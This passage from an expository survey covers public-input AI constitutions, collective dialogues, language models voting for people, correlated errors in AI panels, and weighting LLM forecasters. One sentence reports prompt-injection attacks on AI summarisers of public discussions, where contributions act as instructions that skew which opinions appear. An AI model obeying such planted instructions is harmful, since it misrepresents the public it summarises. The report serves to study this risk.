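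The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model's answers to political survey questions were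 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

The experiment shows that the public's choice of principles can change a model, but not that the model does what the public wants. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles. Participants also didn't vote on what the model should do when two principles conflict, so the researchers left those trade-offs to the model.

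*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring only partly addresses this objection, because it protects a minority that forms its own voting group but not one spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group finds a statement intolerable and everyone else mildly agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement gets in. An "agree" vote also doesn't show how much the person cares.

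### Who has the final say?

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, report an earlier exercise in which the public did judge the finished text. They ran it three times in the United States to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000.

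Participants learned about the topic, wrote their own views and voted on one another's. The researchers picked out statements with support across demographic groups and used the language model GPT-4 to turn them into draft guidelines. Experts and another group of participants then revised the draft. In the final vote, 75 to 81 per cent of participants supported the guidelines, including at least 70 per cent of every demographic group measured.

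We would expect high support from a process that selects points of agreement. That support doesn't show how to handle questions on which people deeply disagree, where the choice of aggregation rule matters most.

In both exercises, the developers could still decide what to do with the results. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over:

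| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation's decision |
| 2 | Produces a decision that stands unless the organisation amends or vetoes it |
| 3 | Produces a binding decision |
| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions and produces a binding decision |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

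Ovadya and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI as having informed Anthropic's work, which fits level 1. Anthropic trained a research model on the public constitution and used one clause from it to train a deployed model. They also list public exercises by Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They consider all of these imperfect early steps that help organisations learn how to run such processes.

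### Language models that vote for people

Many people don't vote, and few have time to study every proposal, so some researchers have tested whether a language model could vote on a person's behalf. A prediction of how someone would vote is a judgment, unlike the person's own preference, because we can check it against their actual ballot. Koster and colleagues relied on such predictions when they trained their AI on simulated voters.

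In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models descriptions of real voters, including their age, education and political views, and asked the models to vote as those people would. They compared the models' votes with people's choices in three US elections and in a participatory budgeting vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose local projects to fund.

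The models' choices matched people's 84.5 per cent of the time in the US elections. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, the match was 28 per cent for a survey before the vote and less than 6 per cent for the vote itself. These scores compare how the model and the person ordered each pair of options. The models were also less consistent than people when the ballot format changed.

Someone's political views already reveal a lot about which of two candidates they will choose, so the US figure is less impressive than it looks. In Aarau, accuracy fell most when the models were not given what people had said about the kinds of project they liked. People may therefore need to give a model much of the information they would have given on the ballot. Newer models may do better than the ones in this study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

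Individual errors mattered less once the researchers combined the votes, but how much less depended on the voting rule. They compared three ways of choosing projects in Aarau:

- **Utilitarian greedy** funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out.
- **Equal shares** divides the budget equally among the voters, and each voter's share can go only to projects they voted for.
- **Phragmén's rule** is another method that aims to represent voters in proportion to their numbers.

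Under the last two rules, the outcome of the AI votes matched that of the human votes 69.9 per cent of the time on average, which Majumdar and colleagues report as 31.6 per cent higher than under the greedy rule. This is partly because equal shares tends to fund more projects, which creates more chances of a match. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects, the advantage fell to 22.8 per cent.

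AI votes also helped more when they replaced people likely to abstain than when they replaced random voters. If people with little trust in institutions don't vote, the result shifts away from what they want, and even a rough prediction of their votes can partly correct this shift.

But errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. If a model predicts one side's votes less accurately than the other's, it can reverse the result of a close election, just as voters' own mistakes can.

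Predicting people's views on individual policies is harder than predicting which candidate they will choose. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers in Brazil who chose between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models that were further trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumed people always support the policies of the candidate on their side of politics.

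Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted. This use is less risky than letting a model cast someone's vote, because the estimate can inform a decision without replacing anyone's ballot. Gudiño-Rosero also studied attacks on AI systems that summarise public discussions. Attackers write contributions that act as instructions to the model, to make it exaggerate some opinions or leave out others.

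### Shared errors among AI voters

Some organisations use panels of AI models to check facts or review computer code. The models are voting on questions with right answers, so Condorcet's theorem could apply if their errors were independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows how far from independent those errors are.

In their reference model, how well an AI does on a question depends on a part that all the AIs share, such as how misleading the question is, and a part of its own. Both parts follow a normal distribution. The *latent correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from the common part. If each AI is right with probability p, the error of a majority of infinitely many AIs is:

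Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and √ρ is 0.5, so the probability is Φ(−0.84/0.5) = Φ(−1.68), or 4.6 per cent. On that share of questions, the common part is so unfavourable that each AI is more likely to be wrong than right, and the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. These questions are like the misleading situations in Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the jury theorem.

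| Latent correlation | Error of one AI | Error of an infinitely large majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 18.8% |

The latent correlation is higher than the correlation between votes. With these figures, a latent correlation of 0.25 produces a correlation of about 0.13 between votes, so the effective number of voters never exceeds eight.

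Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Among freely downloadable models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. If each of these models were right 80 per cent of the time, then under the reference model even a very large panel would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time.

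Asking the same model several times helped even less. The median latent correlation between repeated answers was 1.00 to two decimal places, and a majority of three answers from one model was hardly better than a single answer.

A panel can also change how many votes it requires. If approving a faulty program is much worse than rejecting a good one, the panel might require five approvals out of seven instead of four. Li and Hai used half the questions to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. Under simple majority voting, the average loss was 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how bad each kind of mistake was, assuming that errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlations between errors reduced it further, to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from considering how bad each mistake was, which doesn't require measuring correlations.

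### Learned weights for AI forecasters

Forecasters have often found equal weights hard to beat, but an ensemble of language models is a favourable case for learned weights. Every model can answer every question, so the record of their answers has no gaps, and the models may differ widely in skill.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, the play-money prediction market. He compared the median and three kinds of equal-weight average with two methods that learned from past questions how to combine the answers. The first, logistic regression, gives each model a weight. The second, a small neural network, can also learn more complicated patterns. Both methods had better Brier scores than every individual model and every equal-weight method.

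The two learned methods performed about equally well, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on complicated patterns. Part of the gain may come from pushing combined forecasts further from 50 per cent, rather than from giving better models more weight. Logistic regression can do this, much like extremising, but a plain average can't.

A language model may already have seen the outcome of a past event in its training data, a problem that human forecasting tournaments don't have. Across the original set of questions, the large commercial models appeared to be 35.8 per cent better than the small ones. On questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the gap was only 8.9 per cent. Weights based on the older questions could reward models for having seen the answers. Douven trained the learned methods on 160 of these older questions but tested them on 94 newer ones, so their success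 on the newer questions can't come from models remembering the outcomes.

The advantage of learned weights may be smaller in ensembles of similar models, and 94 questions are too few to show how large it usually is. Douven describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the plain median of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In Douven's study, the language models remained substantially less accurate than the human prediction market, even when he used the market's prices from the date each model's training data ended.

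Both learned methods need questions with known outcomes. A developer could use them to decide how much to trust each model's forecast of how much money a tax will raise. But they can't determine how much weight a chatbot should give to the 20 students who need to know about grants, because no later event will show whose preferences were correct.
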